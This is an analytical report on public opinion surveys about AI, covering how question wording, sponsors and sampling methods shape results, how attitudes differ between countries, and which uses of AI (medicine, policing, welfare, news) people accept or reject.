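| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | not offered | 34% | 11% |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57% | none reported | 42% | not reported |

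All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the middle answer. Roser notes that Pew's negative group outnumbers its positive group by more than five to one, but the ratio is 1.6 to one at Quinnipiac and 1.4 to one at Ipsos. Ratios from different surveys should not be compared, but ratios from the same survey can be compared over time. Pew's, for example, was about two to one in 2021.

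A middle answer draws people from both sides, but not equally. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked the most similar questions. In Gallup's poll, 52% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac didn't offer one, and the share who said harm was 16 points higher than in Gallup's poll, while the share who said good was 25 points higher. Many people who call AI a mixture of good and harm seem to lean towards good when they have to choose.

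In Annenberg's spring survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% chose neither. Quinnipiac asked at almost the same time about an AI data centre in the respondent's community, without a neutral option, and found 65% opposed and 24% in support. The comparison suggests that most people without a settled view lean against local data centres, though the word "AI" in Quinnipiac's question may account for some of the difference.

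Roser's title is too broad. The five questions are mostly about AI overall, and the balance of answers can change when pollsters ask about something narrower. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good for them. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split in a November 2025 Fox News poll of voters, in which 50% said AI was good for day-to-day life and 37% said it was good for society. Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research by 57% to 16%.

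Polls can get different answers even when they ask about people's own lives. Quinnipiac's 55% to 34% result on day-to-day life is much worse for AI than the even split ABC News reported on whether AI is good for people personally. Quinnipiac asked people to predict harm, while ABC News asked them to judge AI as it is now, so someone who finds chatbots useful today but expects to lose work to them later could answer the two questions differently.

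### Definitions, product names and answer formats

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by splitting one sample at random and giving each group a different version of the question. Gillespie and colleagues did this by giving each respondent one of four descriptions of AI. Pollsters rarely publish such tests for AI questions. Pew, Quinnipiac and Annenberg each used a single wording for all their respondents, so comparisons between their polls also reflect differences in date, sample and whether a live interviewer asked the questions by phone.

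Polls vary widely in how they define AI. Quinnipiac's interviewers tell people that AI lets computers do things humans typically do, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". Pew's concerned/excited question has not included a definition since 2022. Epoch AI told respondents that "AI service" meant products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. It also warned that small wording changes between surveys, such as replacing "past week" with "past 7 days", might alter how people report their use.

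Naming a product may make opinion more favourable. For Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), the polling firm RMG Research asked whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. In December 2025, 41% said good and 40% said bad, a much closer split than on most general questions about AI. The poll's sample and answer options also differ from those of the other polls, so the product name may not explain the result. On the same question, 35% said good and 34% said bad in June 2023, compared with 48% and 28% in July 2025. The share saying "bad" dipped in 2025 and then rose, as did the share seeing more harm than good in Gallup's surveys.

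Pollsters also get different results when they ask about excitement and concern separately. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found 80% of Americans very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% must be both. Pew instead uses a single question that has people compare the two feelings, and only one in ten say they are more excited than concerned. Reading Pew's figure as the share of Americans who are excited about AI would miss most of the people Quinnipiac counted as excited.

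Questions that sound alike can also measure different things. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 51% said it was moving faster than they had expected. Someone surprised by the pace can be pleased with it, and someone who expected it can still want it slower. The 13-point difference therefore does not show that opposition to the pace grew between March and September.

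### Polls paid for by interested parties

A company or campaign group that pays for a survey can choose the topics, the answer options and the headline. Ipsos has run an annual survey on AI for Google, which sells AI products. In September and October 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries. Google's report on the results, *From experimental to essential* (2026), states that 53% of people worldwide are more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks, and 46% are more concerned.

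Google gave the American figure, 33% excited, only in the closing section of its article, which added that Canada and the United Kingdom showed similar trends. The 33% is more than three times the 10% who told Pew in June 2025 that they were more excited than concerned. Ipsos used a probability panel in the United States, so the sample is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The middle answer is a likelier reason, since 38% of Pew's respondents said they felt both equally, whereas Google's results divide almost everyone between excited and concerned.

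The worldwide figure also depends on which countries are included. Ipsos interviewed roughly 1,000 people in each country, whatever its population, and describes its main figure for AI use as an average across the 21 countries. If Google's 53% is a similar average, Ireland counts as much as India, and a list with more countries like Mexico and fewer like Canada would have produced a higher number. Online samples in poorer countries can also miss people without internet access.

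Some questions offered one-sided options. One asked people to choose between fostering advances in science through AI and protecting industries that AI might affect through regulation, and 58% chose science while 41% chose protection. Neither answer suited someone who wanted regulation to prevent accidents or fraud rather than to protect an industry. Another question asked whether AI at work would create jobs and ultimately help workers, or eliminate jobs and ultimately hurt them, and people split 50–50. Neither answer fit the view that AI will eliminate jobs but help the workers who remain. Ipsos summarized the even split as "Uncertain impact on work", while Google opened its workforce section by saying that optimism was rising. Google cited a separate question on which 66% thought workers were likely to benefit, up 13 points since 2023.

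*National Tracking Poll* (2026) comes from the other side of the argument. Its sponsor, the Tech Oversight Project, is an American group that campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies. In December 2025 the group's pollster read statements about AI to 1,800 registered voters and asked whether they agreed. The list opened with two harms. On the first, 69% agreed and 20% disagreed that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities. On the second, 63% agreed that it will expose young people to harmful content online.

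A known weakness of agree/disagree questions is that some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. The format seems to have made little difference here. The 69% on jobs is close to what Pew and Quinnipiac found when they offered answers in both directions. In Annenberg's summer survey, which used a balanced scale, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online and 11% expected a positive one.

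The choice of subject probably mattered more. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. Google's survey asked how excited people were about using AI for tutoring, cybersecurity, medical diagnosis and developing new medicines, and majorities were excited about each.

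## How opinion differs between countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI in almost every international survey. How hopeful people in other countries appear depends on the question and on how the pollster recruited respondents. In September 2026, Pew Research Center and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, five days apart. Pew's survey, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Gallup asked about feelings towards AI and found that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

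Lippert reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, and Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) similarly describes high levels of worry in Western countries. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) explains that Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future.

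People often describe Asia and Latin America as hopeful about AI and Europe and North America as anxious. Surveys that recruit people online support this description much more strongly than surveys that reach people by telephone or at home.

### The Ipsos AI Monitor

Every year since 2022, Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries whether they agree with statements about AI. The 2025 survey had 23,216 respondents in 30 countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the average results.

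| Share who agree, average across countries | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| Products and services using AI make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

The list of countries changes from year to year, so a movement of two or three points may mean little. But nervousness jumped 13 points between 2022 and 2023, at about the same time as American concern jumped. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) links the rise in nervousness to the arrival of ChatGPT and adds that attitudes have not shifted much since. In 2026, almost equal shares of people were excited and nervous, and many felt both.

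Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous. In 2025, excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. Britain is near the other end of the range. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous about AI products in the latest survey, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, and 29% were excited.

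The ranking of countries by how favourably they view AI is fairly stable, but the gaps between them have changed. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain, where opinion had been less favourable than in much of Asia. In India, nervousness rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country surveyed, while excitement rose only 2.

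### The University of Melbourne and KPMG study

In the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues, which the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped to fund, 54% of respondents were wary of trusting AI systems. However, 83% believed AI would bring a wide range of benefits, according to Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025).

Gillespie and colleagues found the clearest differences between advanced and emerging economies, as classified by the International Monetary Fund. The last row of the table comes from Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

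| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had some AI training or education | 32% | 50% |
| Report benefits from AI | 65% | 82% |

The 17 emerging economies include the wealthy United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as well as India and Nigeria, and three members of the European Union: Hungary, Poland and Romania. Six countries, none of them in Latin America, showed high use and trust most consistently: India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Australians were the least likely to think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, 30% of them thought so, compared with 42% of all respondents.

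In most of the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, people came to see AI systems as less trustworthy and became less willing to rely on them. In Brazil, the share who were worried about AI rose from half to three-quarters, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%.

This appears to contradict the Ipsos AI Monitor, in which the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose over roughly the same years. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Ipsos asks about "products and services using AI", which have become more useful, while the Melbourne team asked people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, which many people have heard more about since 2022. A person could reasonably have become more positive on the first question and more negative on the second. Both studies found more worry than in 2022.

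### Pew's telephone and face-to-face surveys

Pew asked its concerned/excited question in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, surveying 28,333 adults outside the United States. It interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries, mostly in Europe, and in person in ten, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In Australia and the United States, it used panels of randomly recruited members. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives results for all 25 countries, and the table shows 12 of them.

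| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Have heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 44% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% | 57% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% | 19% | 50% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 18% | 74% |
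| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 36% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 55% |

Across the countries surveyed, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Only in Israel and South Korea were more people mainly excited than mainly concerned.

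In these results, no more than 13% of people in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico were mainly excited about AI, and Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans. Brazilians were much more optimistic in a poll described by GZERO Media (2026), which asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Brazil had the fourth most favourable balance of opinion, after Nigeria, Vietnam and India. Opinion in Asia also varies more than is usually reported. Indonesia was close to the median, and Japan's answers were nearly identical to Germany's.

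### How much of the variation lies between countries

Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how well a person's country predicts their views on AI. They used 2024 data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in 29 countries the same questions about job losses to AI, driverless cars and surgery by robots. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers, and the rest was between people in the same country.

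A person's country can account for a small share of the variation in opinion even when national averages differ widely. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 64% in another of equal size are worried about AI. The variance between the two countries is 0.12², or 0.0144, and the total variance is 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.2496, so country accounts for about 6% of the variation despite the 24-point gap. When the share is this low, a person's country is still a poor guide to what that person thinks.

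The same data show that opinion differs within Asia, and even within Southeast Asia. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery, while people in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions.

### Income and growth

Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne study, thinks trust is higher in emerging economies because AI offers people there greater relative benefits and plays a growing part in economic development. GZERO Media also links optimism in developing countries to hopes of growth. The explanation is plausible, but these surveys do not test it, since none compares opinion with growth rates.

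National income alone does not explain the differences between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found comparatively high trust in AI and positive attitudes towards it in Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia, three of which are among the richest countries in the world. South Korea and Japan are also rich, and concern about AI there was below Pew's median.

Within countries, better-off people tend to be more positive about AI. Ipsos found that 70% of workers in high-income households thought AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 54% in low-income households. In Pew's surveys, people with less education were generally more concerned than people with more. So being poorer does not seem to make people hopeful about AI. If polls find more hope in India than in Italy, the reason must be something that affects the whole country, such as rapid growth or government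 policy, or the way pollsters choose their samples.

### Age and use

Many of the hopeful countries have young populations, and young people are less concerned about AI than older people in most places. In Greece, 18% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those aged 50 and over. A country with more young people could therefore look more hopeful even if people of the same age held the same views in every country.

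Pew's results suggest that age differences don't explain why concern about AI varies between countries. In India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey and South Korea, Pew found no significant difference in concern between younger and older adults, and concern in all six was below the 25-country median. People of the same age also differ between countries. Among Americans under 35, 47% were mainly concerned, a higher share than among people aged 50 and over in Britain, France, Germany or Japan. Gillespie and colleagues also found that the gap between advanced and emerging economies remained after they adjusted for age and education.

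Heavier use is a weaker explanation for high trust in AI than the Melbourne table suggests. In that study, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, and trust was high too. But Stanford HAI points out that measures of AI adoption across whole populations show more use in richer countries. Pew found that awareness of AI was also higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.81 with national income per person. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed twice, employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, but trust in AI fell in most of them.

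### Trust in government and hopes for work

In the Ipsos survey of 2025, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54%, and the United States was lowest at 31%. Gillespie and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of trust in AI was whether people thought current laws and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organizations that develop and use AI.

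Pew's figures can be used to check this without relying on online samples. Across the 25 countries, concern about AI tends to be lower where more people trust their own country to regulate it. The correlation between the share who trust their country to do so and the share who are mainly concerned is about −0.5, but it weakens to about −0.35 without Greece and India, which are at opposite extremes. Some countries do not fit the pattern. Canadians and Australians trust their countries to regulate AI but are among the most concerned, and the Japanese have little trust and little concern.

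The same link appears among individuals. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than mainly concerned people to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of mainly excited people trusted their country to do this, compared with 16% of mainly concerned people. But supporters of the governing party also tend to be more trusting, so some of this trust is about politics in general. People who like AI may be more willing to believe that it is under control.

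Optimism about AI's effect on work varies between countries in much the same way. In 2025, people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were the most optimistic about both their own jobs and the job market. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their own job better, compared with an average of 40% across countries. Stanford HAI also reports that more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected the reverse.

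The newer Pew survey found the same pattern, with people in high-income countries more likely than people in middle-income ones to expect AI to cut jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The United States was the third most pessimistic country, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). But using job expectations to explain why some countries are more optimistic about AI is close to circular, because expecting AI to create jobs is part of being optimistic about it.

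Differences in how each region's news outlets present AI may also contribute, but these surveys can't show whether they do.

### Answering habits and translation

Survey researchers have long worried that people in different countries use the same answer scale differently. People in some countries may be more likely to agree with statements, and people in others to choose a middle answer. Respondents to the Ipsos AI Monitor rate their agreement with statements, so a national tendency to agree could be mistaken for enthusiasm about AI.

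A tendency to agree with any survey statement does not seem to be the main cause of these differences. If it were, the countries with the most excitement about AI would also have the most nervousness. In the Ipsos results, China and Indonesia combine the highest excitement with nervousness below 50%, and many Western countries combine high nervousness with low excitement. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indian respondents trusted India to regulate AI, while 64% trusted the United States, 44% the European Union and 27% China, which suggests that they were not simply agreeing with every question.

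A preference for the middle answer probably affects some rankings. South Korea has the lowest share of concerned people in Pew's table partly because 61% said they were equally concerned and excited. Comparing only the people who took a side reduces this problem. By that measure, South Korea leans towards excitement, by 22% to 16%, while Japan, where 55% chose the middle answer, leans towards concern.

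Translation is harder to rule out. The back-translation check that Gillespie and colleagues used catches outright errors but may miss differences in strength, such as a word for "concerned" that is closer to "frightened". Comparing countries that share a language gives some idea of how much this matters. Concern was 11 points higher in the United States (50%) than in Britain (39%), while Spain, Argentina and Mexico, which all answered in Spanish, were within four points of one another. Translation may shift a country's figure, but it can't explain the large differences among English-speaking countries.

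### Who answers online surveys

The most serious doubt is about the samples. The Melbourne study and the Ipsos AI Monitor both interview people online, and in poorer countries the people who join online panels differ considerably from the rest of the population. The Melbourne study matched each sample to national figures for age, gender and region but not for education, and half of all its respondents had been to university. Stanford HAI notes that the study's respondents in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

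Adjusting for education, as the Melbourne team did, makes a Nigerian graduate comparable with a German graduate, but a Nigerian farmer who never goes online is still missing from the data. Suppose an online panel can reach 40% of a country's adults, and 60% of those adults trust AI, compared with only 30% of the rest. The survey result would be 60%, but the true figure would be 42%.

Pew found that in many countries, people who are online almost constantly are less concerned about AI than others. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. People who have heard a lot about AI also tend to be more excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

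Panel and in-person surveys can give very different pictures of opinion in the same country, as they do in Indonesia. In the Ipsos AI Monitor, Indonesians are among the people most excited about AI, and more than 80% expect it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. In Pew's in-person survey, 43% of Indonesians had heard nothing at all about AI, and 14% were more excited than concerned. A panel of well-connected city dwellers would produce this kind of difference, but the two surveys also asked different questions, so the exact size of the bias is unknown.

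Face-to-face surveys record opinions from people who may have none. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, yet 91% answered a question about whether they were concerned or excited about it. At least about four in ten Kenyans therefore answered without having heard of AI. In India, about a quarter gave no answer, compared with 9% in Kenya.

In Pew's 2025 data, people in poorer countries were only slightly more positive about AI than people in richer ones. The median share who were mainly concerned was 31% in the nine middle-income countries, where all interviews were in person, and 36% in the 16 high-income countries. The median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. The Melbourne study found that trust was 18 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. The two studies measure different attitudes and group countries differently, but much of the enthusiasm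 that online surveys find in poorer countries is probably limited to people who are online. Pew still found less concern in poorer countries, most clearly in India and Nigeria, where many people also gave no answer.

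## Which uses of AI people trust

Opinion of AI seems to vary more with what the AI is used for than with where people live. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 34 points higher in the most concerned country than in the least. When Pew asked Americans about ten uses of AI in June 2025, the share who accepted some role for it ranged from 11% for advice about faith to 74% for weather forecasting. That 63-point range is nearly twice as wide, although the comparison is rough because the two questions differ.

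A single figure for trust in AI averages over people's differing views of its uses. In the same June survey by Pew Research Center, only 13% thought AI would ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them, while 54% thought it would not and 33% were not sure. Yet 70% wanted AI to play at least a small role in searching for financial crimes. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that 52% of UK adults in June 2026 thought AI had more risks than benefits, while 34% thought the reverse. Yet 91% of UK residents surveyed in late 2024 called facial recognition in policing beneficial.

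### Ten uses ranked by Americans

Pew asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in each of the ten areas, with "not sure" as a fourth option. Half of the 5,023 respondents answered for five of the areas and half for the other five, so the margin of error on each figure is a little over two percentage points.

| Area | At least a small role | A big role | No role | Not sure |
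|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 35% | 12% | 14% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Searching for fraud in government benefits claims | 70% | 32% | 15% | 14% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 31% | 18% | 16% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% | 11% | 36% | 18% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 33% | 5% | 47% | 19% |
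| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 27% | 4% | 60% | 13% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 3% | 66% | 15% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 3% | 73% | 16% |

The average of the first column is 48%. Mental health support is the only area that this figure comes close to describing.

"At least a small role" is a low threshold. Someone who would let software suggest suspects but leave every decision to a detective could choose "a small role", and so could someone who would tolerate AI only for clerical work. No more than 35% wanted AI to have a big role in any area. The ranking is better evidence of where people would accept AI than of how much they would rely on it.

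Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, interpret the ranking as a divide between heavy data analysis, where people accept AI, and personal matters, where they reject it. That fits the top and bottom of the table but not the areas in between. For example, 47% want AI to have no part in choosing jurors, even though computers are well suited to sorting long lists of names. And 61% accept AI for identifying suspects, where a mistake can lead to an innocent person losing their freedom.

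Education matters much more for some uses than others. Kennedy and colleagues found that 85% of people with a postgraduate degree accept a role for AI in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. For weather forecasting, the shares are 88% and 62%. But majorities at every level of education say AI should play no role in matchmaking.

### Eight uses in Britain

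The most detailed survey of attitudes to specific uses of AI is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The institute, which studies how technology affects society, ran it with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. For the first of their two surveys, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), they interviewed over 4,000 adults in November 2022 and asked about 17 uses. In slides on both surveys, also titled *How do people feel about AI?*, Modhvadia explains that earlier polls had mostly covered AI or automation in general, or a few familiar subjects such as self-driving cars, and had treated AI as either helpful or harmful.

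The second survey took place in October and November 2024, with 3,513 respondents from a randomly recruited panel of UK residents. They rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each of eight uses, then picked specific benefits and worries from a list for each use. The researchers subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating to get a net score, which is positive when benefit outweighs concern.

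AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan had the highest net score, at 1.34, and 86% called it beneficial. AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan also had a positive score. The table shows the other six uses.

| Use | Beneficial | Concerning | Most common worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | Police rely on it too heavily (57%) |
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% | People get worse at solving problems and thinking critically (66%) |
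| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | Loss of human interaction (82%) |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% | Over-reliance, and neglect of individual differences (60% each) |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | Unreliability (69%) |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | Loss of human interaction (68%) |

People worry about driverless cars and care robots for different reasons, as well as in different numbers. Those who distrust driverless cars mostly doubt that the technology works, so a long record of safe driving might win some of them over. Better engineering would not remove the worry about care robots, because even a robot that never made a mistake would take the place of a human visitor.

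People saw about as much benefit in the six repeated uses in the second survey as in the first, but they were more concerned about all six. The share concerned about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59%, and the net score for cancer scans fell from 1.58. Cancer scans and police facial recognition still scored well above the other uses, while welfare decisions and driverless cars had negative net scores in both surveys. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats these comparisons as indicative because only the second sample included Northern Ireland.

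Some of these opinions are based on very little knowledge. Over 90% of respondents had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims and 24% to assess loans. For those two uses, most people were reacting to a short description they had just read.

### Medicine

People can support AI in cancer scans without believing that it beats doctors. Asked to pick its benefits, 85% of the British respondents chose earlier detection, 64% chose less human error and 46% chose greater accuracy than doctors. At least 40% of the sample called the tool beneficial without choosing greater accuracy. The respondents' most common worry was that doctors would rely on the technology over their own judgement (64%), followed by uncertainty about who would be accountable for mistakes (50%).

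Fewer people see benefit in AI that deals directly with patients. In the same survey, 86% saw benefit in AI that reads scans, 55% in robots that give physical care and 36% in chatbots that offer mental health support. About half thought chatbots would give people faster support, but 62% worried that they would give misleading advice and 63% that users might not realize they were talking to a machine. NatCen, the research organization whose panel supplied the sample, found that people on the political left and right were almost equally likely to see faster access as a key benefit (52% and 50%).

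Americans seem more willing to accept AI in medical research than in their own care. Two-thirds accept a role for AI in developing medicines, but Yam and colleagues found in 2026 that most are uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis or treatment. Pew also asked people to imagine that a doctor offered them a promising treatment and that they later learned AI had recommended it. Forty-five percent said they would feel worse about what the doctor had told them, 13% better and 41% no different. The treatment is equally promising either way, so the loss of confidence comes from learning that AI recommended it. People were predicting their own reactions, though, and a patient who was already getting better might care less.

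### Policing and welfare

Police facial recognition is the clearest case of a high-stakes use of AI that the public accepts. In the British survey, 89% thought it would speed up the identification of wanted criminals and missing people, and 66% thought it would be more accurate than police officers. But 56% worried that it would gather and share personal information, and 54% worried that it would lead to false accusations.

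Approval of facial recognition is weaker among people for whom it may work least well. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research showing that such systems have classified white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. In its survey, 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police use, compared with 39% of the public. Only 198 Black people took part, so the margin of error for that group is about seven points, well below the 18-point gap with the public.

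People are less positive about AI in welfare decisions, though these too involve a public body judging individuals. 52% thought AI would be faster and easier, and 43% thought it would save money. Many doubted that a computer would take account of a claimant's circumstances. Concern was higher among Black respondents (71%) than among the public as a whole. For AI generally, people on low incomes had lower net scores than people on higher incomes, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, digital skills and awareness.

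One explanation is that people judge a system by whether they expect it to be used on them. Most people do not expect the police to look for them, but many have claimed benefits or can imagine doing so. The answers by ethnicity and income fit this explanation, as does the finding that 70% of Americans accept the use of AI to search benefits claims for fraud, which targets cheats. But neither team asked respondents whether they expected to be affected, so the explanation is a guess.

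The Ada Lovelace Institute also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. The most common answer was laws and regulations, at 72%, up from 62% in the earlier survey. This was followed by a procedure for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information about how a system had reached its decision (61%).

### News

There is much more evidence on trust in AI for news than for any other use, mainly because the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford surveys it every year. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* uses a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institute ran the same survey in 2024. Both surveys used opt-in panels, and the researchers disregard differences of two percentage points or less.

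The share of people who had used generative AI in the past week rose from 18% to 34% between the two surveys, and the share who had used it to get news rose from 3% to 6%. People did not become noticeably more comfortable with AI in journalism in that time. The table shows the share who were comfortable with each of four ways of producing news in 2025.

| Who produces the news | Comfortable |
|---|---|
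| AI alone | 12% |
| Mostly AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly a human journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| A human journalist alone | 62% |

Comfort with news from a human journalist alone had risen four points since 2024, so the gap between human and AI news widened slightly. The largest step in the table is the 22 points between AI news with human oversight and human news with AI assistance. Adding human oversight to AI news raises comfort by only nine points, which suggests that promising to keep "a human in the loop" reassures few readers. One reason may be that many doubt the promise, since only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it.

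People are also more comfortable with AI doing work they do not see. Most respondents were comfortable with journalists using it to correct spelling and grammar (55%) or to translate (53%). Fewer were comfortable with journalists using it to write headlines (41%), rewrite an article for different audiences (30%), make a realistic image when no photograph exists (26%) or create an artificial presenter or author (19%). Respondents in Japan and Argentina were generally more positive than those in Denmark, France, Britain and the United States.

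Readers expect AI to benefit publishers more than it benefits them. Respondents compared news produced mostly by AI under human oversight with news produced entirely by a journalist. More people expected the AI-produced news to be cheaper to make than expected it to be more expensive, by a margin of 39 points. More also expected it to be less trustworthy than expected it to be more trustworthy, by 19 points. When Pew asked people in the United States to imagine learning a lot from an article on a news site they often visit, then finding out that AI had written it, 56% said they would be less confident about what they had learned.

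In an online survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, 20% said they trust the news they get from AI chatbots, while 37% said they trust most news most of the time, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). According to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026), 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust them, compared with 17% of everyone else.

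The overall 20% is therefore mostly the opinion of people who don't use chatbots for news. One person in ten does so in a given week, and fewer than half of these users (44%) say they trust them, compared with 17% of everyone else. If the number of users grew and each group kept its current level of trust, the average would rise. But new users might be more doubtful than current ones, who are unusually keen followers of the news.

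Countries where more people trust chatbots for news also have more people using them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reproduces the institute's chart, in which differences in trust account for 81% of the variation in use between countries. The chart cannot show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust.

Britain ranks lowest on both measures, with 6% trusting chatbots for news and 4% using them for it. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026* that trust in news generally is also low there, at 30%, and lower still in the United States, at 25%. But British trust in chatbot news is only a fifth of trust in news generally, whereas worldwide it is more than half. The Reuters Institute suggests that the tone of media coverage of AI probably influences trust in chatbots, but did not test this.

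In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 63% of UK residents called general chatbots such as ChatGPT beneficial. The questions, dates and sampling differ from those of the Digital News Report, but a gap of 57 points suggests that many Britons who find chatbots useful would not rely on one for news. Concern about accuracy may be part of the reason. In the 2025–26 survey by DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, 74% worried that AI might give inaccurate information, although the benefit people named most often was easier access to information or advice (47%).

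### What separates accepted uses from rejected ones

None of these surveys experimentally varied one feature of a system at a time, so none can prove why people accept some uses of AI and reject others. Some included direct questions about a feature, and the answers show what people say they prefer. Other explanations are inferred from the rankings of uses, which differ in many features at once.

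The best-supported explanation is that people trust AI more when a human makes the decisions. The four ways of producing news differ in little except the amount of human control, and comfort rises with each increase in it. In the British survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, but people saw more benefit than concern in AI that only assesses the risk of a loan going unpaid. When Pew asked Americans about an AI program that would itself decide whether they got a loan, 57% said this would make them feel more negative about applying. The two loan questions were asked in different countries, so they support this explanation only loosely.

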